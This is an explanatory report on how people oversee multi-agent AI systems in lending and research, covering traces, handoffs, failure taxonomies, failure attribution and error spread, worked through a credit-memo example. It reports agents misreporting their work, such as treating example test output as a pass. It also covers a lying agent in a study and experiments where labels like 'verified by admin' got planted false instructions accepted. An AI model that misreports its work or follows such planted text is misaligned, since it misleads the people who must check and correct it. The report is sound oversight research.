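# Human Oversight of Multi-Agent AI Outputs in Finance, Research and Other High-Stakes Work

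## What are multi-agent AI systems, and what does it mean for a person to oversee them?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of two or more AI agents that divide a task and pass messages or files to one another. Firms use these systems to search documents, analyse data, build financial models and write reports, and people then lend or invest based on the results. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines human oversight broadly as supervision of an AI system by at least one person who usually has the authority to influence the system's actions or their effects. That person can read all of a chatbot's answer, but a team of agents may produce hundreds of intermediate results before anyone reads any of them, so overseeing the team involves choosing which results to look at and when.

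### Agents, tools and traces

The basic component of a multi-agent AI system is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. On its own, the model answers a prompt and stops. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to carry out a task. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a web search or a program that runs code. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, says there is no agreed definition of an agent. It distinguishes the range of actions open to an agent, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to reach the goal. For example, an agent that can only read a loan database may plan all of its own work but be unable to alter a record.

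*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in a short set of equations. At step t, the agent has a history, hₜ, which begins with the task. The model chooses an action based on that history, aₜ = π(hₜ). The environment returns an observation, oₜ = E(aₜ), and the software appends both to the history to give hₜ₊₁. For example, the action might be a search for a company's annual report, and the observation might be the text of the report.

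The agent works from its history. When the history grows longer than the model can process at once, the software cuts part of it. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a lead agent that saves its plan to a separate memory so that the plan isn't lost to such cuts.

A trace is the full record of a run, with every message, tool call and intermediate result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome. An agent may end its run by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Similarly, when an agent says in a trace that it checked a figure against a filing, only the recorded tool call is evidence that it opened the filing. Products differ in how much of a job one trace covers. In OpenAI's *Tracing*,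 a guide for developers, a trace covers one turn of a longer session, so a reviewer who wants the whole job may have to collect several.

### How a team passes work along

A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. A single agent keeps everything it has read in one history, but as Kim and colleagues point out, each agent in a team has to compress what it found into a message. The next agent works from that message without seeing the original material. Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and assembles their results. Anthropic found that its orchestrator had to give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task.

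Kim and colleagues compare four ways of organising a team. In an independent team, the agents work in parallel without contact, and each sends its result to an aggregator, which in the study's tests joined the results without comparing them. In a centralised team, the orchestrator hands out tasks and receives results, and the workers don't communicate with each other directly. In a decentralised team, all the agents can message each other, and they debate in rounds until they reach a consensus. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct links between workers. IMDA describes another common pattern, the sequence, in which each agent's output feeds the next. Real systems often mix these patterns.

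Coordinating several agents adds a lot of overhead, and whether it improves the results depends on the task. Kim and colleagues found that, compared with a single agent, overhead was 58 per cent higher in independent teams, 263 per cent in decentralised teams, 285 per cent in centralised teams and 515 per cent in hybrid teams. On Finance Agent, a set of entry-level analyst tasks, single agents averaged a score of 0.349 and centralised teams 0.631. On a planning game set in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can do at the same time, whereas each step of the game depends on the one before.

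Those comparisons are useful evidence because the researchers gave teams and single agents the same computing budget. Anthropic reports a larger gain of 90.2 per cent on an internal research test, but it also reports that its multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as a chat, while agents generally use about four times as many. Some of that gain may come from the extra computation.

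The advantage may also be shrinking. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt on tasks where a single agent already scored above 45 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 64.37 per cent on Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark. The test conditions differ, so we can't tell from these two figures whether a team still helps on finance tasks.

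### A credit memo, and its real counterparts

In a hypothetical case, a lender is weighing a five-year loan of $20 million to a manufacturer and wants a credit memo, the document that assesses whether a borrower can repay. One agent reads the company's filings and extracts figures such as revenue and debt. A second collects market data, including interest rates and competitors' results. A third builds a financial model that forecasts the cash available for repayment, and a fourth writes the text. An orchestrator assigns the work, passes results between agents and assembles the memo. A human analyst then signs it, taking on any legal duties the signature brings, and the lender decides on the loan.

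This is a centralised team. Each of the four workers receives an assignment and returns a result, so there are at least eight handoffs before the analyst sees the output. The revenue figure goes through five of them, from the filings agent to the orchestrator, then to the modelling agent and back, then to the writing agent and back. The provenance of that figure is the record of where it came from and who produced, changed or approved it. The analyst is the reviewer, a person who examines the system's output. A lender could add a checking agent, which looks for errors in another agent's work.

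The closest real system belongs to DBS, Southeast Asia's largest bank by assets. According to The Asian Banker, DBS announced on 19 August 2026 that it had extended an agentic credit-assessment tool from a pilot of 150 users to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers. The agents write a first draft of a credit memo from annual reports, industry research and internal records. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* adds that credit memos and related work can take up to 40 per cent of a relationship manager's time, and that the bank wants to cut that time by at least 30 per cent.

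Accounts of the system's size vary slightly. finews.asia counts more than 70 tasks, DBS refers to as many as 70 agents, and Computer Weekly describes a chain of roughly 70 to 80. None of these figures measures the drafts' accuracy. DBS says a credit manager reviews the draft and makes the final decision.

Other lenders can now buy much of this kind of system ready-made. Quartz (2026) reported on 5 May that Anthropic had released ten agent templates for financial firms, for work that includes drafting credit memos and auditing financial statements. In these templates, a main agent gives subagents jobs such as choosing comparable companies or checking methodology. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) discusses a far more ambitious design by Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, still only a proposal, in which about fifty agents would criticise and vote on one another's investment work around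 the clock.

The credit memo is an example of integrated AI research, in which agents do the retrieval, analysis and writing as one process. A person who uses a search engine and then a spreadsheet sees the material when switching tools. In integrated research, agents pass the material to each other, so the person may not see it between steps.

In Anthropic's research system, for example, a lead agent plans, sends out subagents to search, combines their findings and decides whether to search further. Once it has finished, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the report to find where citations belong. Each footnote in the finished report therefore shows a source that the citation agent matched to the claim afterwards. A reader needs the trace to learn which subagent found the claim and what it read at the time.

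### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes when errors cause serious harm, are hard to reverse, or fall on someone other than the user. The errors that matter are escaped errors, which are still present when somebody acts on the output. In IMDA's illustration of reversibility, an agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time but cannot take back an email it sent to an outside party.

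The hypothetical loan meets all three conditions. The lender could lose much of the $20 million, and it cannot easily recover money the borrower has already spent. A wrong refusal would harm the manufacturer, which did not choose the system and may never see the memo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents that act in the world, calls for people in this position to have notice, a way to contest the result and an institution accountable for it.

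### Four forms of oversight

People shape an agent's work before it starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers set limits for their agents in advance and drafted plans with them. Once the work is under way, a person can examine it in four ways.

| Form | When the person looks | What the person usually sees | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
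| Approval before use | Before anyone relies on the output | The final text, sometimes with its sources | Accept, edit or reject it |
| Monitoring | While the agents work | Steps from the trace as they happen | Pause, redirect or stop the run |
| Review of a sample | At intervals, often after release | Some outputs, with sources or traces if the firm kept them | Correct those outputs and change the system |
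| Audit after the event | After a loss, a complaint or an official request | The stored trace and outside records | Establish the cause and require changes |

Approval before use is often called "human in the loop", and monitoring is often called "human on the loop". The first term is imprecise, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that people apply it to anyone from the person who sets the goal to the one who investigates an incident, although each sees different information. A person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a single tool call, and watching every call may still mean missing the important one among hundreds.

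When a person must approve work before it is used, much depends on what the reviewer is given. An analyst with only the final memo can judge whether it is coherent and plausible. An analyst who also has the filings can do a tie-out, which means matching each figure to the document it came from. The trace also shows how the figure passed through the system and what the agents left out. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* draws a related distinction between overseers who form a judgement independently of the system and those whose judgement rests partly on the system's own representations. An analyst who knows the manufacturer only through the memo is in the second group.

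IMDA advises firms to keep approval requests short and clear and to avoid giving people long logs. That advice suits a request to delete a file better than a memo full of figures. A firm can also ask for approval earlier in the process. According to IMDA, agents at Bank of Singapore draft memos on the sources of a client's wealth, and people review the work after the agents have assessed the financial documents and again at the end.

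A person monitoring an agent can control its actions only while they can still be stopped. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that if an agent asks for approval after taking an irreversible step, the person has been notified but has no control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a person should confirm high-impact actions before an agent takes them. It proposes that the software pause only the action awaiting a decision and let unrelated work continue, so that firms have less reason to cut back on oversight to save time.

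Reviewing a sample of outputs mostly gives a person power over the system rather than over each output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) contrasts a radiologist who corrects one patient's AI-written report with a designer who watches results across many tasks and eventually retrains the model. At Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, 60 per cent of internal IT requests are minor and fully reversible, such as password resets. An agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample of them biweekly. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30 per cent, and agents do not handle the rest. The lender could also review a sample of its memos, but the reviewer would not catch a bad loan outside that sample.

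Dayos's reviewer works from the agent's logged reasoning and confidence score, but IMDA itself warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did. This problem is more serious in an audit, where the records may be the only evidence left. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, ranks an agent's own account below evidence from sources the agent does not control. In its hypothetical example, the agent's books show 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

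They consider a record good if a reviewer can use it to reconstruct a single decision, including the inputs, tool calls and any human intervention. None of the studies they surveyed recorded enough to do this. A lender that wants to be able to audit a loan years later has to decide what to store before the first memo goes out.

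## At which points does work go wrong between agents?

Work can go wrong at a handoff even when every agent does its own task correctly. In the hypothetical credit memo, the lender wants to compare the manufacturer's debt with its earnings, usually measured as EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). EBITDA is a rough guide to the cash a business produces before it pays its lenders. The loan's terms limit debt to 7.0 times EBITDA.

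The filings agent finds EBITDA of $200 million for the year to June and passes on the figure without the period it covers. The modelling agent takes debt of $1,200 million from the December balance sheet and calculates a debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 6.0. But EBITDA for the year to December was only $160 million, so the true ratio is 7.5, which is above the limit. The company earned $40 million less from July to December than in the same months a year earlier, which explains the whole difference because both 12-month periods include January to June. Because the period was left out, the lender misses both the breach and the fall in earnings behind it.

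Neither agent's work looks wrong, because the filing does give $200 million and 1,200 divided by 200 is 6.0. A reviewer who looks for the $200 million in the filing will find it, so a tie-out catches this error only if it covers the period as well as the amount.

### The MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard catalogue of failures in agent teams, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 traces from five open-source systems that wrote software or solved maths problems. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. The experts started without a list of failures, labelled what they saw, and continued until new traces showed no new kinds of failure.

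Three annotators then independently labelled the same five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times with different traces. In the final rounds their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.79 on two systems not used to build the taxonomy.

OpenAI's o1 then did most of the labelling, using the definitions and some labelled examples to go through 1,642 traces from seven systems. It missed nearly a quarter of the failures the experts had marked, and about a sixth of the failures it reported were ones the experts had not marked.

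MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. In the latest version of the paper, system design issues account for about 44 per cent of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32 per cent and poor verification for 24 per cent. Some later work, such as *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), still quotes an older breakdown of about 42 and 37 per cent for the first two. The percentages add up to 100, so each is a share of all the failures found, not the chance that a run will fail in that way. The nine most frequent modes are below, with invented examples from the credit memo.

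| Failure mode | Category | Share | Example in the credit memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating finished steps | System design | 15.7% | The filings agent extracts the same accounts three times |
| Acting against its own reasoning | Misalignment | 13.2% | The modelling agent notes that it needs December earnings, then uses the June figure |
| Not recognising when to stop | System design | 12.4% | The orchestrator keeps asking for a figure that the filing doesn't contain |
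| Not following the task's requirements | System design | 11.8% | The writing agent omits a section the lender asked for |
| Incorrect verification | Verification | 9.1% | A checking agent approves the ratio after repeating the division |
| Missing or incomplete verification | Verification | 8.2% | No agent compares the memo with the filings |
| Drifting from the task | Misalignment | 7.4% | The market-data agent writes a history of the industry |
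| Not asking for clarification | Misalignment | 6.8% | The modelling agent doesn't ask which year the earnings cover |
| Stopping too early | Verification | 6.2% | The orchestrator assembles the memo before the market data arrives |

Withholding information that another agent needs, the failure mode closest to the missing period, made up only 0.85 per cent. In an example from Cemri and colleagues, a phone agent had the required username format but didn't pass it to the supervisor agent, which didn't request it. Login attempts failed repeatedly, and the task failed as well.

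A failed login is visible in the trace, but a ratio of 6.0 looks normal. Anyone labelling that trace would have to reopen the filing to notice the omission, so the real share of such failures may be higher than 0.85 per cent. These failures may also be unusually damaging. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of two systems and found withheld information almost only in the failed runs, whereas poor verification was common in successful runs too.

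The researchers also tried repairs in ChatDev, a simulated software company. The agent playing the product chief sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the constraints. New role instructions let only the senior agent end a discussion, and success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent. Another repair made the team repeat its reviews until the technology chief was satisfied, and success rose from the same 25.0 per cent to 40.6. These gains are only three and five more programs, so they are weak evidence. On HumanEval, a standard coding test, the same repairs raised the score from 89.6 per cent to 90.3 and 91.5 respectively.

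Two changes to a team of AI agents had mixed results on 200 maths problems. With GPT-4, clearer instructions and a verification step raised accuracy from 84.75 to 89.75 per cent, but dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised it only to 85.50 per cent, a gain that could easily be chance. With GPT-4o, each change added between four and five percentage points.

The traces came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and similar or weaker models, so the failure rates are out of date. The mix of failures also depends on the system. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to failed runs of agents that could consult a stronger model, and found mostly incorrect verification and ignored input from another agent. Ignored input was only 1.9 per cent of the failures in the original data. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that each system needs a list of failures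 drawn from its own traces, since a general list can't reflect its tools, roles and subject matter. A lender could use MAST as a starting checklist, but it would have to measure its own failure rates.

### Coordination failures in current models

Newer models still perform much worse when they have to coordinate. In January, *CooperBench* (2026) compared one agent doing a whole software job with two agents doing half each. Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent.

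In November, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. They wrote 85 pairs of requests that compete for the same piece of code. For example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, another wants it in descending order, and each agent rewrites the same sorting command. An agent that saw both requests satisfied both in 62 per cent of cases. Two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, did so in 16 per cent. On 70 pairs whose parts had to fit together, the single agent succeeded in 86 per cent of cases and the two separate agents in 57 per cent.

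Each agent generally passed the tests for its own half, much as the two agents in the credit memo did. Telling the agents about each other made little difference, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents wrote about the right subjects, but often read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. These pairs had no orchestrator, so the size of the loss may be different in a centralised team like the lender's.

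In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why pairs of agents fail at puzzles that one agent can usually solve alone. They split the facts of each puzzle between two agents and tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Failing pairs tended to state facts that neither agent had been given, not ask for facts they lacked, answer before combining what they knew, and accept an answer without working it out again. The weakest models' success rate fell by about half when they worked in pairs, and stronger models' fell less. Adding an instruction against each habit recovered about 38 per cent of the loss, give or take 14 points.

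Agents running on later models still fail to check each other's claims. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The work included legal documents, customer records and contract negotiations, and each agent had files that the others couldn't see. Agents occasionally redid a calculation, but the study found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In the credit memo, such an agent might repeat the division but wouldn't look up the period.

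The agents in that study also rarely asked for what they needed. They contacted each other mainly when the task's wording pointed to a document another agent held. Otherwise they often continued without the missing information, and some final reports listed documents as "not provided" when they were held by an agent nobody had contacted. The agents represented different people or organisations, which makes checking harder than in a lender's own team. A modelling agent with access to the filings might behave better, but the study didn't test that.

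Individual agents also still make mistakes, but these are not much more common in failed runs than in successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates among open-weight models, some on financial questions, with 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 per cent of both groups, but failures to recover from an error appeared in 94 per cent of the failed debates and 37 per cent of the successful ones.

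Among MAST's failure modes, the evidence of persistence is strongest for three: agents fail to ask for clarification, ignore what other agents send, and verify work poorly. Agents also still repeat work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes coding agents that redid the work of the agents they replaced because they had inherited none of the progress.

### Edge cases at a handoff

Several other errors resemble the missing period. Each row of this table changes one thing in the worked example. The correct starting figures are debt of $1,200 million and EBITDA of $160 million for the year to December.

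| Mismatch | What happens | Ratio in the memo | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | The model uses EBITDA of $200 million for the year to June | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Unit | A note lists a further loan of 80,000, in thousands of dollars, and the model adds $80,000 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Currency | The EBITDA of 160 million is in euros, each worth $1.10, and the model treats it as dollars | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Legal entity | The model uses the parent company's own debt of $900 million and omits its subsidiaries' | 5.6 | 7.5 |
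| Stale file | The company has corrected its EBITDA from $175 million to $160 million, but the model reads the old copy | 6.9 | 7.5 |

The other errors make the borrower look better than it is, but the currency error makes it look worse, so the lender might refuse a loan that meets its limit.

A more structured handoff would prevent many of these errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an insurance example in which one agent passes a claim to another as separate fields, such as the policy number, incident date and amount, instead of a paragraph. The filings agent could likewise fill in separate fields for the amount, unit, currency, period, legal entity and file version. Ordinary software could then block any calculation that divides two figures whose periods end on different dates, but it couldn't detect a period that the filings agent had entered wrongly.

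Stale copies are a known problem in software. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) constructed tasks around 12 helper functions in which one agent relied on code that another was changing. The changes interfered in 97 per cent of cases, and an ideal message about the other agent's change recovered 82 per cent. The tasks were designed to reproduce the problem, so the 97 per cent isn't an estimate of how common it is. For a lender, the equivalent would be to notify every agent that a filing has a new version.

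Work can also go wrong when two agents each assume that the other has checked it. The filings agent might leave the matching of periods to the modelling agent, which has the ratio's requirements, while the modelling agent assumes it has received figures for the right year. Cemri and colleagues found a real case in a trace from a software team. One agent reported test output and said that it was "just an example", but the planning agent thanked it for running the test and assumed the software had passed.

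Teams also stop too early. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 in the coding tool Claude Code, in a mode that ends the session when the main agent ends its turn. In four runs, this cut off subagents that were still working. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents routinely submitted their work before the agents they had contacted replied, and did so more often in larger teams. A credit memo finished this way could lack its market data and still read smoothly.

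The remaining edge case is context lost when an agent summarises a long history. In *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), three models compressed conversations into 25 words. The summaries preserved at least 92 per cent of the working facts in full and dropped none, but they dropped 25 to 39 per cent of the phrases that limited how a fact could be used, such as "not confirmed". The study was about privacy, and it counted times among the facts that survived, so it doesn't show that a summary would drop a reporting period. In finance, the closest equivalent to the dropped phrases is probably the word "unaudited" or "preliminary" next to an earnings figure.

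How often a binding condition loses its force at a handoff between agents varies widely by model. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), this happened in 2.9 per cent of runs with GPT-5.4 and 70.4 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro, both without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4's rate was 17.6 per cent, although each GPT-5.4 figure is based on only 68 runs.

Summarising repeatedly does more damage than summarising once. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small puzzle worlds with hidden rules. Either eight agents played one round each, leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next, or a single agent played all eight rounds and kept its whole history. Across six models, including GPT-6 Astra, the agents passing notes missed 19 to 48 per cent of what the single agent gained from experience.

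To find out why, Liu added two more conditions. Let M be the average score of the single agent with its full memory and R the score of the chain of notes. F is the score when each new agent receives the full record of earlier rounds. C is the score when it receives a short note, but the writer of that note could consult the full record. The loss then splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

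The terms on the right are the costs of changing the agent, of summarising once, and of summarising earlier summaries. For GPT-6.1 Sol, in the ten worlds where it lost most, the scores out of five were M = 4.24, F = 4.29, C = 3.47 and R = 1.65. This gives:

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Summarising summaries caused 70 per cent of the loss, and changing the agent caused none. Asking for better notes hardly helped. The puzzles are artificial, so we can't tell from them how much a credit team would lose. Liu's remedy is to keep the full record and write each new summary from it. In the credit memo, the writing agent would work from the filings and the model as well as from the orchestrator's summary of them.

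### Finding the agent and step at fault

When a memo is wrong, the lender needs to know where the error came from. Researchers call the task of finding its source failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error makes the run fail. Step accuracy is the probability that a method picks this step. Agent accuracy is the probability that the responsible agent took the step the method picks, which is an easier test because the same agent may act many times.

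The period mismatch shows why attribution is hard. The filings agent left out the period, and the modelling agent used the number without asking about it. The orchestrator may also have contributed, if it asked for "annual EBITDA" without naming a year. A correction at any of these steps would have kept the error out of the memo. Under the earliest-error rule, the orchestrator would then be at fault, but a credit officer might reasonably blame the modelling agent, which was the only one that had both figures. Checking each step for false statements would not locate the fault, because no step contains one. Finding an error is not enough either, since most runs contain errors that do no lasting harm. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91 per cent of their successful debates.

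The first widely used test of automated failure attribution was Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs. Each run is labelled with the agent responsible and the decisive step. Ren and colleagues report that the best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step. Those results are now out of date, and so are the runs, which all came from systems using GPT-4o, according to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026).

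More recent figures are better for finding the step but not the agent. *DeFA* (October 2026) reports results on the same dataset for a simple method in which a model examines the trace one step at a time. With three different models, the method found the right agent in 41 to 47 per cent of cases and the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent. It came within three steps in about 60 per cent. The paper uses this method as a baseline for its own, so these aren't the best scores available. A reviewer facing hundreds of steps would still benefit from a tool that usually narrows the search to seven, as long as the reviewer remembers that the error is outside that range in about four cases out of ten.

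A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids much of the dispute over blame by creating failures deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted a controlled error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, which produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. Each inserted error has one source by design, unlike the period mismatch, which several agents could have prevented.

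The method may also have less information in practice than in a test. *BLADE* (2026) evaluates attribution without giving the method the correct answer to the task, which is closer to the situation of a lender who suspects a memo is wrong but doesn't yet know the true ratio.

Ren and colleagues note that the records agent systems typically keep are far more useful for detecting a failure than for locating its origin. It would help if the lender stored every handoff message, because a reviewer could then add the missing period to the modelling agent's input, rerun that step and see whether the ratio changes. An agent can respond differently to the same input, so the reviewer should repeat the run several times both with and without the period.

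## How does one agent's mistake become the whole team's answer?

If work passes through five steps and each step is right 98 per cent of the time, the result is right about 90 per cent of the time, because 0.98⁵ = 0.904. With 20 steps the figure falls to 67 per cent, and with 50 steps to 36 per cent. This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier error.

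A team does better than this if later agents repair some of the errors. Suppose an agent that receives wrong work corrects it half the time, and an agent that receives correct work still makes a mistake 2 per cent of the time. If x is the chance that the work is wrong after one step, the chance that it is wrong after the next is 0.5x + 0.02(1 − x). The result is right about 96 per cent of the time after five steps, and that figure barely changes however many steps follow.

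Very long chains can therefore work if few errors survive from one step to the next. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error after its designers split the task into single steps. If errors were never corrected, a million-step chain in which each step was 99.9999 per cent reliable would finish without an error only 37 per cent of the time.

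A mistake can also do more damage than the simple calculation suggests, because later agents build on it. If the filings agent in the credit memo example overstates EBITDA, the modelling agent can do its arithmetic correctly and still produce a wrong debt ratio and repayment forecast. The writing agent then describes the borrower as safer than it is. The chance that the memo contains an error hasn't changed, but the memo now contains several wrong statements that support one another.

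An agent that would have been right alone can give up its correct answer when another agent sends it a wrong one. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), a study of single handoffs, found that the receiving agent moved towards the specific wrong answer in the message, even when it had enough evidence to correct it.

### A model of how a false claim spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how one false claim spreads through a team. In this model, an agent adopts the claim when its output asserts the claim or depends on it. If the false claim is that EBITDA for the year to December was $200 million, a modelling agent that reports a ratio of 6.0 calculated from that figure has adopted the claim, even if it never states the figure.

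Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim at round t. The coverage of the claim is the average over all n agents:

S(t) = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(t)

In a single run, coverage is the share of the team that holds the claim. Xie and colleagues define false consensus as coverage that rises above a threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. For example, with a threshold of 0.7, a team of five reaches false consensus when at least four agents hold the claim for that many rounds.

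The probability for each agent changes from one round to the next as follows:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product Π runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that a message from an agent holding the claim persuades the reader in that round, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it. The first term covers agents that kept the claim, and the second covers agents that have just adopted it.

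Repetition has a large effect in this model. When Xie and colleagues fitted it to decentralised teams, where all the agents read one another, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025. An agent that reads one message containing the claim has a 37 per cent chance of adopting it. An agent that reads three such messages has a chance of 1 − 0.63³, or 75 per cent, even if all three come from the same original mistake. In every type of team, δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim.

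In the model, a claim also begins to spread only if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) measures how strongly the team's links feed back on each other. In the credit team, an orchestrator exchanges messages with four workers, so ρ(A) is 2. With the β of 0.67 fitted to centralised teams, βρ(A) is 1.34 and δ is zero, so the claim should spread.

The condition doesn't work for every team. In a strictly one-way sequence, ρ(A) is zero, so the condition predicts no growth, yet an error can still reach the end. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated measure of risk. The model also uses the same β for every agent, whereas *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to misleading input and combines those responses along the workflow to predict how far an error will spread.

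### What happened when researchers planted errors

Xie and colleagues tested how far one error spreads by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the instructions of a team's first agent. They ran the test in six popular software frameworks for building agent teams. In five, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in teams with agents assigned to review the work. This is a harsher test than an ordinary mistake would be, because an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions.

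How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two centralised frameworks, an error planted in the orchestrator reached the whole team every time, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of the team in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. For the lender, a mistake in the orchestrator's assignment, such as asking for "annual EBITDA" without naming a year, is therefore likely to spread further than a mistake by the market-data agent.

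The wording of a false claim also affected how often it corrupted the final output. A bare claim sent as an ordinary message did so in fewer than 12 per cent of runs in almost every setting, although one setting reached 46.7 per cent. When the researchers added phrases such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", the rate rose to between 85 and 100 per cent in five frameworks and between 32 and 52 per cent in the sixth. Agents evidently reject many false claims, but a label that signals authority can be enough to get one accepted. In a credit team, marking a figure "checked" could have the same effect even if nobody had checked it.

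Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. An intervention at the second step came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one at the sixth step came after 3.9. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because contaminated work will accumulate the longer everyone waits, even if the agents don't resist correction.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) provides better evidence that errors persist. In its experiments, each agent held part of the evidence needed to establish a fact. When one agent with key evidence lied, honest agents sometimes kept passing on the false evidence after the liar had left. Adding observers with no first-hand evidence reduced agreement on the false answer, but the group remained uncertain instead of reaching the right answer.

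### When a chain weakens an error

Other experiments found that later agents reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. They broke each answer into separate claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that known facts gave its claims less support. The amplification factor is the last agent's score divided by the first agent's, so a factor below 1 means that the chain reduced the error and a factor above 1 means that the chain amplified it.

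| Chain | First agent's score | Last agent's score | Amplification factor | Change in factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.837 | 0.795 to 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.645 | 0.789 to 0.769 |

Both chains weakened the errors, but their factual accuracy also fell slightly. Changes to individual claims help explain this. Between one agent and the next, 35.2 per cent of claims were corrected and 19.4 per cent became less wrong, while 21.3 per cent stayed wrong and 7.3 per cent got worse. Agents also deleted 11.4 per cent of claims and spoiled or needlessly removed another 3.8 per cent that had been right. A chain can therefore lower its error score partly by omitting claims. In a credit memo, an omitted warning about the borrower could matter as much as a false statement.

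Part of the improvement probably comes from the choice of models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment and Llama 3 70B always wrote third, and Llama had the lowest error score. When the researchers tried other orders, GPT-5.3's error score was about 0.33 when it wrote last in a chain of three, compared with 0.42 when it wrote first. This suggests that revision helps, but by less than the factor of 0.645 implies.

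An AI judge supplied part of each score, which adds some uncertainty. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found that when an agent in a travel-planning team reported a teammate's mistake, such a judge could count the report as a new mistake. A study with this flaw would make a team that catches errors look like one that spreads them.

These results don't contradict those of Xie and colleagues, because the tasks were different. The chains answered general questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and DNA, so a later model could often correct an earlier one using information from its training. A private manufacturer's EBITDA isn't in that training, so a later agent in the credit team can correct the figure only by opening the accounts. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent that went back to a source to check another's factual claim.

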